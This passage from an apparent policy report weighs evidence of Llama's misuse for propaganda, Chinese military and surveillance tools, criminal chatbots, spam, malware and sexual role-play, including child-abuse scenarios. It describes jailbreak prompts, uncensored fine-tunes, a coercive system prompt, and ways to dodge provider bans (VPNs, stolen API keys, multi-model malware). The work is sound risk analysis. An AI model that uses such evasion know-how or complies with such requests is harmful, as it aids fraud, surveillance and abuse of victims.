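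A refusal like that may only send the user to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which covers the same Chinese operator, warns that such people may use different models at different stages of their work. Open weights ensure that one of those models will always be available.

The model's output was unreliable. The operators asked it to return each article as JSON, a format that labels the parts of a text so that another program can put the headline, body and other parts in the right places on a web page. If the model adds a chatty remark, the program may publish the remark as news. Recorded Future found several signs that the operators struggled to get clean JSON. The company suggests that removing the refusals had made the model worse at following instructions, and expects the network to keep making such mistakes.

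That explanation may be right, but there are others. Small models are generally worse at following a format, whether or not anyone has altered them. Recorded Future also found stray model text in CopyCop's headlines in June 2024, before it reported any evidence of Llama, so careless publishing seems to be at least part of the problem. Still, a network that publishes thousands of articles without reading them would post a lot of faulty text even at a low error rate, like the one Sokhansanj found in altered models.

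Dougan also wanted a model without what he called Western bias, but Llama was trained on much the same sort of text as ChatGPT. An uncensored version will write a pro-Russian article when told to, but its output is not particularly pro-Russian otherwise. Dougan therefore asked TASS for articles. Recorded Future does not say whether the agency provided them.

### How far the stories travelled

Researchers often describe the reach of such campaigns with the six-category Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. A campaign in Category 1 stays within one community on one platform. By Category 3 it has spread through several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 the mainstream media pick it up. In Category 5, politicians or other prominent people repeat it. In Category 6, it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

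Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories 3 and 4 and have reached 5 in the past, which is a high rating for a propaganda network. The rating reflects stories that people made and influencers promoted, so it does not show that Llama is an effective propaganda tool. The report does not claim that the rewritten filler, which is most of what the model produced, found a large audience of its own.

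Two campaigns that OpenAI stopped in October 2026 are a useful comparison because both relied on ChatGPT. The Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, targeted Latin America and ran a research centre whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to offer small and midsize publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

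| Campaign | Model | Main use of the model | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Probably Llama 3, on its own servers | Rewriting news to fill fake sites | 3 to 4, and 5 in the past |
| Dark Clark | ChatGPT | Writing reports to superiors | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | ChatGPT | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | ChatGPT | Writing batches of social media comments | 2 |

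Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). Its operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork. Their most elaborate trick was to pose as education officials in Lima and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, the nationalist whom Moscow cites when it portrays Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. The trick required a fake email address and some knowledge of Polish history, and either a language model or a person who writes good Spanish could have helped with the wording.

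Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations and found that the ones getting their material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake social media accounts. CopyCop's experience matches this, which suggests that distribution matters more to an operation's reach than a cheap supply of text.

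These ratings are judgements by different companies, and some are too high. OpenAI had once placed the operation behind an outlet called Newstop Africa in Category 3, largely because of apparent partnerships with other organisations. In August 2025 the outlet's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets.

The bans also show the powers and limits of a hosted provider. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' reports to their superiors, compare them with the press and conclude that some of the boasts were false. It could then close the accounts and pass what it knew to the authorities. No company has that opportunity with CopyCop's server. But both banned groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get round OpenAI's restrictions on their countries. The first Iranian article that OpenAI identified came out in July 2025. By the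 time OpenAI announced the ban 15 months later, the invented journalists had placed nearly 100 articles.

Other Russian operators have not abandoned hosted models as Dougan did. Lautman describes invoices that investigators found in July 2026, which show that a Russian influence network called Politology had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. Its staff presumably thought the better models were worth the risk of exposure.

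Llama probably added little to the risk from CopyCop. Without it, Dougan could have used one of Mistral's models, some of which are also uncensored, or paid for ChatGPT through a VPN. Llama protected him from a ban and saved him some money on work he was already doing. There is no sign that it brought his stories more readers.

Propaganda written for machines may be an exception. At the Moscow round table, Dougan described an aim of filling the internet with Russian claims so that chatbots would repeat them. The filler might matter for this purpose even if no person reads it, since a chatbot that finds the same claim on ten sites may treat them as ten sources. Recorded Future takes this risk seriously but doesn't measure CopyCop's effect on any chatbot, and it thinks another Russian network, Portal Kombat, is probably publishing more. Evidence of such an effect would make Llama's contribution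 look larger, because this is the one use for which the operator mostly needs cheap text in bulk.

### ChatBIT

In November 2024 the news agency Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had turned Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. The report alarmed people in Washington and has since become a standard example of the risks of open weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a more modest goal in the underlying paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. They wanted a model that would answer questions about military affairs without inventing facts. "Open-source intelligence" here means information gathered from public material such as news reports, and is unrelated to open-source software.

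Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and the other four worked at two universities in Beijing. The team collected about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Stanford's researchers had used the same method, with different examples, to make Alpaca.

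Published copies of the Reuters report differ on which Llama model the researchers used. The Japan Times (2024) called it Llama 2 13B, while Profit called it Llama 13B. The paper's abstract gives the name as LLaMA-13B, which normally means the first release. If the researchers used that release, they may well have got it from the leaked copies, in which case the leak matters more here than Meta's later decision to let everyone download its models.

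To test ChatBIT, the researchers compared its answers with those of Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot also derived from Llama. They used four standard scores, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored higher on all four, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. These gains are small, since the scores normally run from 0 to 100.

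The scores are also weak evidence of better intelligence work. Fine-tuning a model on military dialogue teaches it to imitate that dialogue's phrasing, which raises its overlap with answers written in the same style. An answer can score well and still get the range of a missile wrong. The researchers concluded that ChatBIT was more accurate and reliable, but none of their four scores measures factual accuracy.

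Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* reported that ChatBIT had reached about 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models. EM360Tech's *Chinese Researchers Used Meta Llama to Develop AI Model for Military Use* (2024) instead applied the 90% to the models that ChatBIT had beaten. The abstract contains no such figure. It may come from Vicuna, a chatbot whose makers advertised it in 2023 as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. If so, EM360Tech's reading is closer, because the figure originally described a different chatbot. Nobody has explained how the researchers would have measured it.

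The evidence of Llama use is strongest for ChatBIT, because its makers named the model they started from. The evidence that ChatBIT mattered to the Chinese military is much weaker. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that the paper on ChatBIT does not specify a military use, and nobody has shown that any unit adopted it. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) describes it as a model designed to support military operations. Its makers may have hoped for that, but they tested it as a chatbot that answers questions.

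The marginal risk was also small, though for a different reason than in CopyCop's case. Llama attracted Chinese military researchers because it was efficient and easy to adapt, according to an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. But by the end of 2023, Chinese companies such as Baichuan and Alibaba had published models of about the same size. Llama may have saved the researchers some months. An analyst at Georgetown University, whom Reuters also consulted, doubted that anyone could keep this technology from China.

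### Meta's response on military use

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It added that a single outdated version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Both points are fair, but they are in tension, because Meta was presenting its ban on military use as a safeguard while implying that it doesn't much matter whether the ban works.

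On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. Xataka On presented the change as a response to ChatBIT. The news may have affected the timing, but Meta probably needed more than three days to prepare an arrangement with so many companies.

After making the exception, Meta no longer objected to all military use of Llama, only to its use by certain armies. The United States needed the exception because its agencies and contractors take licences seriously. It did not affect the Chinese researchers, who had used Llama without asking for permission.

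The Chinese military is still interested in language models, but there is less sign that it depends on Llama. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes patent applications for systems that would write intelligence reports and process satellite images. In one, filed in December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on public sources and on data from spies, intercepted signals and maps, so that it could help at every stage of intelligence work. This model may never have been built, and if it was, its value would come mainly from the secret data. Recorded Future also thinks the army and its suppliers have probably bought generative AI for studying public sources. By 2025 they had plenty of Chinese models to choose from, many of them far better than the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

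### Peer Review

The surveillance case became known because a developer asked ChatGPT to fix some code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts that the company had banned and nicknamed "Peer Review". The users wrote in Chinese, worked during Chinese office hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. Some were promoting a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant.

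According to the users' sales material, the product collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, then picked out discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations abroad about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that they had sent their findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and people selling a product to security services have an incentive to exaggerate.

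The user of a separate account in the same group had ChatGPT debug and modify code that seemed designed to run the monitoring tool. The model named most often in that code was "llama3.1:8b", the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, running through Ollama. Llama would do the tool's analysis and writing. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its own models, and could not tell whether, how or where anyone had used the code.

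The model name in the code is a more precise technical trace than anything in the CopyCop case, because it gives the family, version and size. It shows which model the developer intended to use. "Most often" suggests that other models were named too. The same user mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model while working on a different program for analysing malware. A developer can replace one model with another in Ollama by changing a few words.

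The name in the code is also that of the ordinary Llama 3.1, which has its refusals intact, and nobody had to remove them for this task. Deciding whether a post mentions a protest is similar to the work companies give language models every day to track what customers say about them, so the request looks harmless by itself. It becomes surveillance because of who receives the answers, which the model cannot detect. Meta's policy forbids espionage, but training a model to refuse harmful requests would do very little to enforce that rule here.

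Of the three Llama cases, this one could have hurt identifiable people most directly. People who protest against the Chinese government from abroad may have relatives in China, and a list of who plans to attend a demonstration would help anyone who wanted to pressure them. There is no public evidence that the tool led to such a list or that anyone was harmed by one.

Llama's marginal risk in this case is again low, though this is less certain than for ChatBIT. Qwen models of a similar size were free to download by late 2024 and better suited to Chinese, and simpler software had been searching social media for keywords for years. A language model improves on keyword search because it can recognise an invitation to a protest that never uses the word, and can summarise thousands of posts for an official who doesn't read the language. Open weights also let the developer keep that work hidden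 from OpenAI, whose rules ban unauthorised monitoring of people. But Qwen offered all these advantages too, and the developer evidently knew of Qwen.

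## Spam, fraud and cybercrime

The senators who wrote to Zuckerberg in 2023 expected open models to be used for spam, phishing and malware. Criminals have since used language models for all three, and some have used Llama. But when investigators have identified the model, it has usually been a model other than Llama, most often a hosted one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Where a model enters a fraud

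The operators of an investment scam on a messaging app need people to contact, an opening message and weeks of friendly conversation before they mention an investment. Afterwards they have to move the victim's money somewhere the bank can't recover it.

A language model probably saves scammers the most work in their conversations with victims. One person can keep up only a limited number of chats at once, and each must be in a language the victim finds natural. A model can draft and translate replies for all of them. OpenAI's report on Peer Review also describes a suspected romance and investment scam in Cambodia whose operators used ChatGPT for this kind of work.

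Spammers could already send the same opening message to a million people with little effort. A model varies the wording, which helps messages get past filters that look for repeated text, and it removes the clumsy grammar that used to make many scams easy to recognize.

Models can also help choose targets. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Windows computers. The program uses the three language models to rank the stolen data by how much money it could bring, then sends assessments of the victims over Telegram. Claude and Gemini are hosted models from American companies, and Kimi comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

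Moving the money is the part of a scam that has changed least. Scammers still need bank accounts in other people's names, or a cryptocurrency exchange that does few checks on its customers. A chatbot can write a cover story for the bank, but it can't supply the account. If accounts are scarce, automating conversations with victims will bring in less extra money than one would expect from the labour saved.

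Most of the writing involved in fraud doesn't require a very good model. A small Llama model on a home computer could do it, so fraud is one of the misuses of Llama one would most expect to find.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

In 2023 people began selling chatbots to criminals on underground forums, under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 212 "malicious LLM applications" from that year. Fourteen were services for sale, and the other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, sites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model.

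The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven of them. They looked for the underlying model in source code, network traffic and the hosting sites' own pages. Three services gave only partial clues, so the team collected 15,114 replies from six candidate models and trained a classifier to recognise each model's output. Its precision and recall in testing were both 0.87. In all they found eight models:

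| Model | Origin | Services | Public projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI, hosted | 3 | 174 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, hosted | 0 | 6 |
| Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | OpenAI, hosted | 3 | 0 |
| Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k | Anthropic, hosted | 0 | 16 |
| Pygmalion-13B | Derived from LLaMA | 0 | 2 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Derived from Llama 2 | 1 | 0 |

The other two services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts, text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Such prompts also circulated for free. When the researchers tried public ones on GPT-3.5, some of the code was nearly identical to MakerGPT's.

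Llama derivatives account for three of the 205 cases with an identified model. This very low share mostly reflects where the researchers looked. Poe and FlowGPT users could only choose from the models those sites offered, and a criminal who ran Llama at home would not appear in the count. The bar for calling a project malicious was also low. Its page had to suggest bad intentions, and it had to give a usable answer to a malicious prompt at least once in three tries.

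FreedomGPT is the service that ran on Llama 2. Its makers called their model Liberty, and their code repository linked to a download of Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, which the classifier also identified as the underlying model. This is good evidence because it combines the operator's own statement with a technical trace. It is less clear that FreedomGPT was a criminal enterprise, since it had an ordinary public website and its makers advertised it as a chatbot that answers "without judging your questions". The researchers included it because it was on sale on Hack Forums and would write malware and phishing emails when asked.

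Pygmalion-13B has an even weaker connection to crime. Its makers fine-tuned LLaMA for role-play, including sexual role-play. Two FlowGPT users then built projects on it that would also produce malicious material.

### How well the chatbots worked

The researchers tested the services with 31 malicious prompts taken from sellers' own advertisements. FreedomGPT did badly compared with the best services that used OpenAI's models. Only 21% of its answers to requests for malicious code would compile, compared with 67% for EscapeGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Most of its phishing emails were readable, but only 13% were both readable and able to get past a spam filter, compared with 67% for WolfGPT, which ran on Davinci-002. None of FreedomGPT's phishing pages worked in a browser, while all of EscapeGPT's did. In 2023 a buyer who cared about results had good reason to prefer a service built on a hosted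 model, but not every such service was better. BadGPT and XXXGPT, which also used GPT-3.5, wrote worse phishing emails than FreedomGPT.

Even the better services performed poorly. The nine services made 50 attempts to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre program, and none succeeded. In another test, 83 people in the United States recognised 78% of the phishing emails the services had written, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Most of the services' emails urgently demanded personal information, which people have learned to distrust. The test left out sender addresses and links, so it is weak evidence of how well the emails would work in a real inbox, and today's models write far better.

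The team also compared the services' output with 71 recent real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and found nothing similar enough to count as a match. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a language model can write a different email each time and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

The later history of these services is better evidence about open weights. OpenAI retired both Davinci models in January 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. FreedomGPT was still available in March, and Meta could not have retired the underlying model in the same way. However, CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT, which depended on jailbreaks, also survived. A service could survive a model's retirement without open weights, as long as the provider had another model to jailbreak.

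### WormGPT and its customers

WormGPT, probably the most famous of these services, has no known connection to Llama. Its seller claimed to use GPT-J, an EleutherAI model that was already available to hobbyists before LLaMA. If so, criminals built WormGPT on open weights that would have existed without Meta.

Lin and colleagues could not check the claim because they paid for access to WormGPT and never received it. Several people on the forums had the same complaint. FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT also took the researchers' money and delivered nothing. The team followed two cryptocurrency addresses and found that WormGPT had collected $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. There was evidently demand for a criminal chatbot, but the payments don't show how much its buyers stole.

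At least two later services reused the name WormGPT but ran on other models, one on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral.

Claims about the models inside these products are often unreliable, and researchers sometimes repeat them. The later census by Lin and colleagues mentions reports that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J. But in the earlier study, the team's classifier had identified the model as GPT-3.5, and the team had also seen GPT-3.5 named in EscapeGPT's network traffic, which is much better evidence than the reports.

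### What forum users recommend

For the census, Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums (Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums) for the names of uncensored models. They found 32 relevant listings that together mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications, including WormGPT and another service, NanoGPT, that claimed to use GPT-J. The advertised purposes were mainly erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

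In the other 12, users gave advice rather than selling anything. They explained how to build a free substitute for WormGPT or FraudGPT and recommended 60 models for the purpose. One user posted a script for a home-made "DarkGPT", unrelated to the service of that name, and listed four models that could power it. Two of them, Guanaco-13B-Uncensored and Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, are Llama derivatives. The third is derived from Microsoft's Phi-2, and the fourth from Upstage's SOLAR, which uses Llama's architecture.

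This is the most direct evidence that people on criminal forums pointed each other to Llama. It also suggests that they didn't much care whose model they used, since the script's author offered two Llama derivatives and two alternatives for the same job. Nobody knows how many readers followed the instructions or what they did afterwards. The number of listings, 32, is small, though the search would have missed any seller who didn't mention the model.

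Forums may be poor evidence of what serious criminals do. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that most people discussing AI on forums were fairly unsophisticated, and that more capable ones left far fewer traces there.

### Nytheon AI

The clearest case of a criminal service running on Llama dates from 2025. Simonovich (2025), in *Uncovering Nytheon AI*, describes a chatbot platform on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted. Its operators advertised it on Telegram and on the Russian hacking forum XSS. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, retrieved the list of models from the platform's own back end. There were six, all running through Ollama:

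| Name on the platform | Underlying model | Advertised or apparent use |
|---|---|---|
| Nytheon Coder | Llama 3.2 | Code and general writing |
| Nytheon Vision | Llama 3.2-Vision | Reading images |
| Nytheon AI | Llama 3 | Ordinary, policy-abiding answers |
| Nytheon GMA | Google's Gemma 3 | Summaries and translation |
| Nytheon R1 | Reka Flash 3 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Nytheon Coder R1 | Alibaba's Qwen2 | Code |

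Ollama is useful evidence here because Simonovich also recorded which models it had loaded. The technical evidence of Llama's use is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets.

The platform is less impressive than the list suggests. Nytheon Coder is a Llama derivative that a hobbyist originally made for uncensored fiction and role-play, according to SC Media. Nytheon Coder R1 was built for code but has only 1.8 billion parameters. Five of the models shared a long instruction to swear and comply with illegal requests. The interface, including its version numbers, looks very much like a renamed copy of Open WebUI, the free program also found at a web address tied to CopyCop's Dougan. If that is right, the operators mostly assembled what other people had already published.

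Simonovich warns that Nytheon could support tailored phishing, malware that keeps changing its code, and forged documents, but he documents no victims. Although Llama was convenient for the operators, half of their models came from other companies, and they could probably have replaced the Llama models within a day.

### Bulk spam on social media

Spam campaigns are easier to observe because their output has to be public. In mid-2023, Filippo Menczer and colleagues at Indiana University found more than a thousand automated Twitter accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Menczer explains in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that the operators were careless and let telltale posts through. The network, called "fox8", appears to have used ChatGPT.

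The following year, a network on X did switch to an uncensored model. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified 686 accounts that had published over 130,000 posts, mostly supporting Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The accounts only replied to real users, which guaranteed a few readers even though almost nobody followed them. They also chatted about sport, probably to look more human. The two Clemson University researchers thought an American campaign was more likely to be running the network than a foreign government.

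The operators began with OpenAI's models and switched to Dolphin in June 2024. Linvill and Warren could tell because some posts contained text in which the model identified itself as Dolphin. Other posts contained fragments of an instruction that Eric Hartford, Dolphin's creator, had published on his blog. The instruction tells the model that it will receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys and that a kitten will die each time it refuses. At least one post was still a refusal.

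This is strong evidence that Dolphin was used, but almost no evidence that Llama was. Hartford published the instruction with a Dolphin model derived from Mistral's Mixtral, but it could be used with any version of Dolphin. None of the leaked posts identifies the base model, so it should be recorded as unknown.

It is unclear what the operators gained by using Dolphin. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) points to its looser restrictions. Output did rise sharply from mid-June, but that may have been because a presidential debate was due later that month and the election was approaching. Money was probably not the reason, since GPT-3.5 could have written all 130,000 replies for less than $100 at OpenAI's 2024 prices. The operators seem more likely to have wanted to avoid refusals and a possible ban.

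The spam accomplished little with either model. By mid-September the posts had received 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters.

### Malware that calls a model

Ordinary malware carries all of its instructions with it. Some newer programs contact a language model while they run, so that they can write fresh code or decide what to do on a particular computer. Researchers have named the models in six of them:

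| Malware | What the model does | Model |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Writes ransomware or code for remote control | GPT-4 |
| LameHug | Guides the search for data and its theft | Qwen 2.5-Coder |
| PromptLock | Writes scripts for the malware to run | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b |
| PromptFlux | Rewrites the malware's own code every hour | Gemini |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Helps choose the next action | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini |
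| VOLTA | Ranks victims by value | Claude, Gemini and Kimi |

None of them uses Llama. Several use open-weight models, but the criminals didn't necessarily run those models themselves. LameHug, for example, sends its requests to Hugging Face's servers. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that people can use Qwen there for free without giving a credit card. Hugging Face could in principle cut off that access, just as OpenAI can close an account.

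PromptLock is the exception, since it uses an open-weight model through Ollama instead of a company's service. Researchers at New York University wrote it as a demonstration, but the security company ESET mistook it for an active threat, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts. Real criminals might avoid this design because even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes, which makes downloading it onto a victim's computer conspicuous, and it may run too slowly there to be useful. They could run the model on their own server, but they would have to pay for it and keep it hidden.

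Some of the other programs may never have attacked anyone either. MalTerminal is probably the oldest, because it relies on an OpenAI connection that went out of use in November 2023, but The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it. Google's analysts considered PromptFlux experimental, but they had seen other AI malware in active use and concluded in late 2025 that such malware had entered "a new operational phase", according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*.

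Criminals seem to have made little use of AI-enabled malware so far. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples with some connection to AI, including malware that merely imitates an AI brand. Most were demonstrations or security tests, and only 12 had appeared on computers running monitoring software from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Other companies' customers may have seen more, but these figures suggest that researchers were writing much more of this malware than criminals were using.

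### Why fraud losses cannot be divided by model

Police forces publish large totals for online fraud, but nobody can calculate what share involved Llama. Victims can report how the fraudster made contact, how much money they lost and how they paid, but they usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages, let alone which model. Investigators often can't either, unless somebody seizes the fraudster's computer.

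Better records would only partly solve the problem of attributing losses to Llama. Suppose a victim loses $40,000 to a scammer who found her through a stolen customer list, used Llama for the first messages and ChatGPT for translation, then phoned her himself. The loss cannot sensibly be divided among these methods. It is more useful to estimate how much she would have lost if Llama had not existed. She may well have lost the same amount, because the scammer would have used another model or written the messages himself.

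Totals for "AI-enabled" fraud may also include cloned voices and faked video, whereas Llama produces text. A rise in such a total could come entirely from voice cloning, or from people becoming more willing to report fraud.

### What criminals gain from open weights

Open weights give a criminal the same protection from monitoring and bans that they gave Dougan, and the model will behave the same way next year. For simple, repetitive work like spam or the early stages of a scam, these advantages may outweigh the lower quality of a small model.

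Criminals also use hosted models, which are stronger than local ones, need no equipment and come with tools that can carry out long programming tasks. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompts that Cisco's security researchers collected from criminals' own machines, which were running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The analysis shows that some criminals accept the risk of leaving a record with an American company. Because it was about cloud services, it can't show how many use local models instead.

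They can reduce that risk. Developers often leave the keys to their accounts in published code, as Intezer explains, and a thief who finds one can use a strong model at the developer's expense and under the developer's name. Others use computers that strangers have left open to the internet. Malware can also spread its requests across several models. CLOSEDQUORUM uses four and can keep working if one becomes unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Its operators get some of the permanence of open weights without having to run a model.

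The marginal risk from Llama in this area looks small. In 2023 criminals could already jailbreak GPT-3.5, and the best services built on OpenAI's models were more likely than the one built on Llama 2 to produce code that compiled and phishing pages that loaded. Criminals who wanted a private model could use GPT-J. Llama was a real improvement on GPT-J, so it probably helped some people write better scam messages on their own computers. By 2025 they could get the same help from Qwen, Gemma or Mistral, as Nytheon's operators did.

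This judgement is least certain for long scam conversations, where a model saves the most labour. A group that runs thousands of them has good reason to use a private copy of Llama, because an outside provider might notice the pattern. No public case shows a group doing this, but victims would have no way of knowing. The best chance of finding out is for police who raid scam compounds to record which model files are on the computers.

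## Sexual role-play and text depicting child abuse

People who want sexual text about children have a stronger reason than fraudsters to use open weights. A hosted model may well write a scam email, because the request can look like one for any other email. Requests for sexual text about children are much easier to recognise, and companies such as OpenAI refuse them and ban people who keep making them. At least one business has openly used Llama to supply this text, but most of the sexual use that researchers have found involves only adult characters.

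### Adult role-play

In role-play, the user chats with a model that plays a character. Somebody writes a description of the character and the scene, and the program puts it at the start of every conversation to keep the model in character. Much of this role-play is erotic fiction, which is popular with users of language models generally. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that over a quarter of fiction prompts are sexually explicit, and that the true share is probably higher.

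Makers of uncensored models cater to this demand. In the census by Lin and colleagues, 3,446 models were advertised for role-play with sexual, violent or similar themes, and 413 for hacking. Their count of 14 malicious applications on GitHub is less alarming than it sounds, because all of them were for role-play or storytelling of this kind, including one that imitated Hitler.

### The sites and their models

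Lin and colleagues also studied websites that sell or give away uncensored chat. They started with 853 applications from online directories and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind 65 of them, using settings pages, network traffic and users' discussions. Of those, 52 ran at least one uncensored open model, and 37 of the 52 offered sexual role-play.

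That share is probably too high for uncensored sites in general, because the researchers included everything listed in two directories of sexual chatbots. It also counts sites with any kind of sexual role-play, not only those that sexualise children.

The most common uncensored model was MythoMax-L2-13b, a Llama derivative offered by 18 of the 52 sites. PromptLayer's *MythoMax-L2-13B-GGUF* entry describes it as a merge of two other models, made for role-play and storytelling and covered by Meta's Llama 2 licence. The next most common were lzlv_70b, another merge of Llama 2 models, on 10 sites, and a Dolphin model derived from Mixtral, on six.

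These figures show which models the sites offered, but not which ones people chose. Forty-one of the sites had more than one model, and 37 also offered a closed model or one with its safeguards intact. A visitor to a site that offered MythoMax may have used only GPT-4o.

Licences had little influence on the operators. Twenty-five of the 52 sites made commercial use of an uncensored model whose licence forbids it.

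### Chub AI

The strongest evidence linking Llama to sexual text about children comes from the founder of the site Chub AI. For *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders in the AI sex companion business. Most of those building uncensored chatbots said Llama had been integral to their work, and the founders of eight services, including Chub, said they used or had used Meta's models.

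Chub opened in March 2023 as a place to share and try out role-play scenarios. In July, the month Meta released Llama 2, Chub launched its own chat service on that model, starting at $5 a month. By January 2024 the founder, who goes by Lore, said the site's revenue was more than $1 million a year. The reporters found over 500 scenarios that sexualised children, and these were the most popular kind on the site. Lore said he did not moderate the text that users submitted.

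Chub's operator, Lore, said himself that the site used Llama, which is the strongest grade of evidence. It is also unusually clear what Llama added. Lore credited the open release with starting something like a gold rush, and pointed to the licence that let developers use Llama 2 commercially. Chub's homepage appealed to people "Banned from OpenAI".

Meta could have enforced its acceptable use policy here, because Chub was a public business whose founder had told reporters which model he used. A Meta spokesperson told Weiss and Sternlicht that the company could revoke licences and report developers to the police, but gave no example of Meta doing either.

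### The exposed role-play servers

The other good evidence came from a survey by the security company UpGuard (2025), which was not looking for sexual material. In March 2025 it searched the internet for exposed servers running llama.cpp and found about 400 at any one time. The program has an optional debugging page that shows the text people are sending to the model. Its developers advise against turning the page on in normal use, but 117 of the servers had it open to anyone.

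Most of the 117 showed very little activity. Fifty showed a stock test question about particle physics, and 44 showed no prompt at all. Three had very long prompts for erotic role-play, and two of those were busy. UpGuard read their debugging pages once a minute for 24 hours, without sending anything to the models, and collected 952 different messages.

UpGuard counted the scenarios by comparing the first 100 characters of each message, which are normally part of the description of the character and scene. It found 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children between 7 and 12 years old.

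Five of 108 scenarios is just under 5%, but that percentage is weak evidence about role-play in general because it comes from two servers on one day. UpGuard did not report the share of messages. It is also unknown how many people wrote the five scenarios. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that the data contained no usernames and that UpGuard could not trace it to any website. The messages were in five languages, which suggests that several people were using the servers. At least one of the other scenarios specified that every character was over 18.

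The three servers each ran a different model, and UpGuard recorded the names:

| Model | Built from | Llama derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight-Rose-70B | Llama 2 | Yes |
| L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b | Llama 3.3 | Yes |
| magnum-72b | Alibaba's Qwen2 | No |

PromptLayer's model directory gives the models' origins. Its *Midnight-Rose-70B-v2.0.3* entry lists the Llama 2 licence, and its *L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b* entry lists Llama 3.3 as the base, although "R1" in the name refers to a DeepSeek model. The *magnum-v1-72b* entry names Qwen2.

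UpGuard did not report which two of the three servers were the busy ones. At least one of them must have run a Llama model, because magnum is the only one of the three models not derived from Llama. It is a little less certain that a Llama model generated any of the text about children. UpGuard's introduction attributes such text to both busy servers, which would mean that one did, but its detailed count combines the two servers. If the introduction is loosely worded, all five scenarios could have been on a server running magnum.

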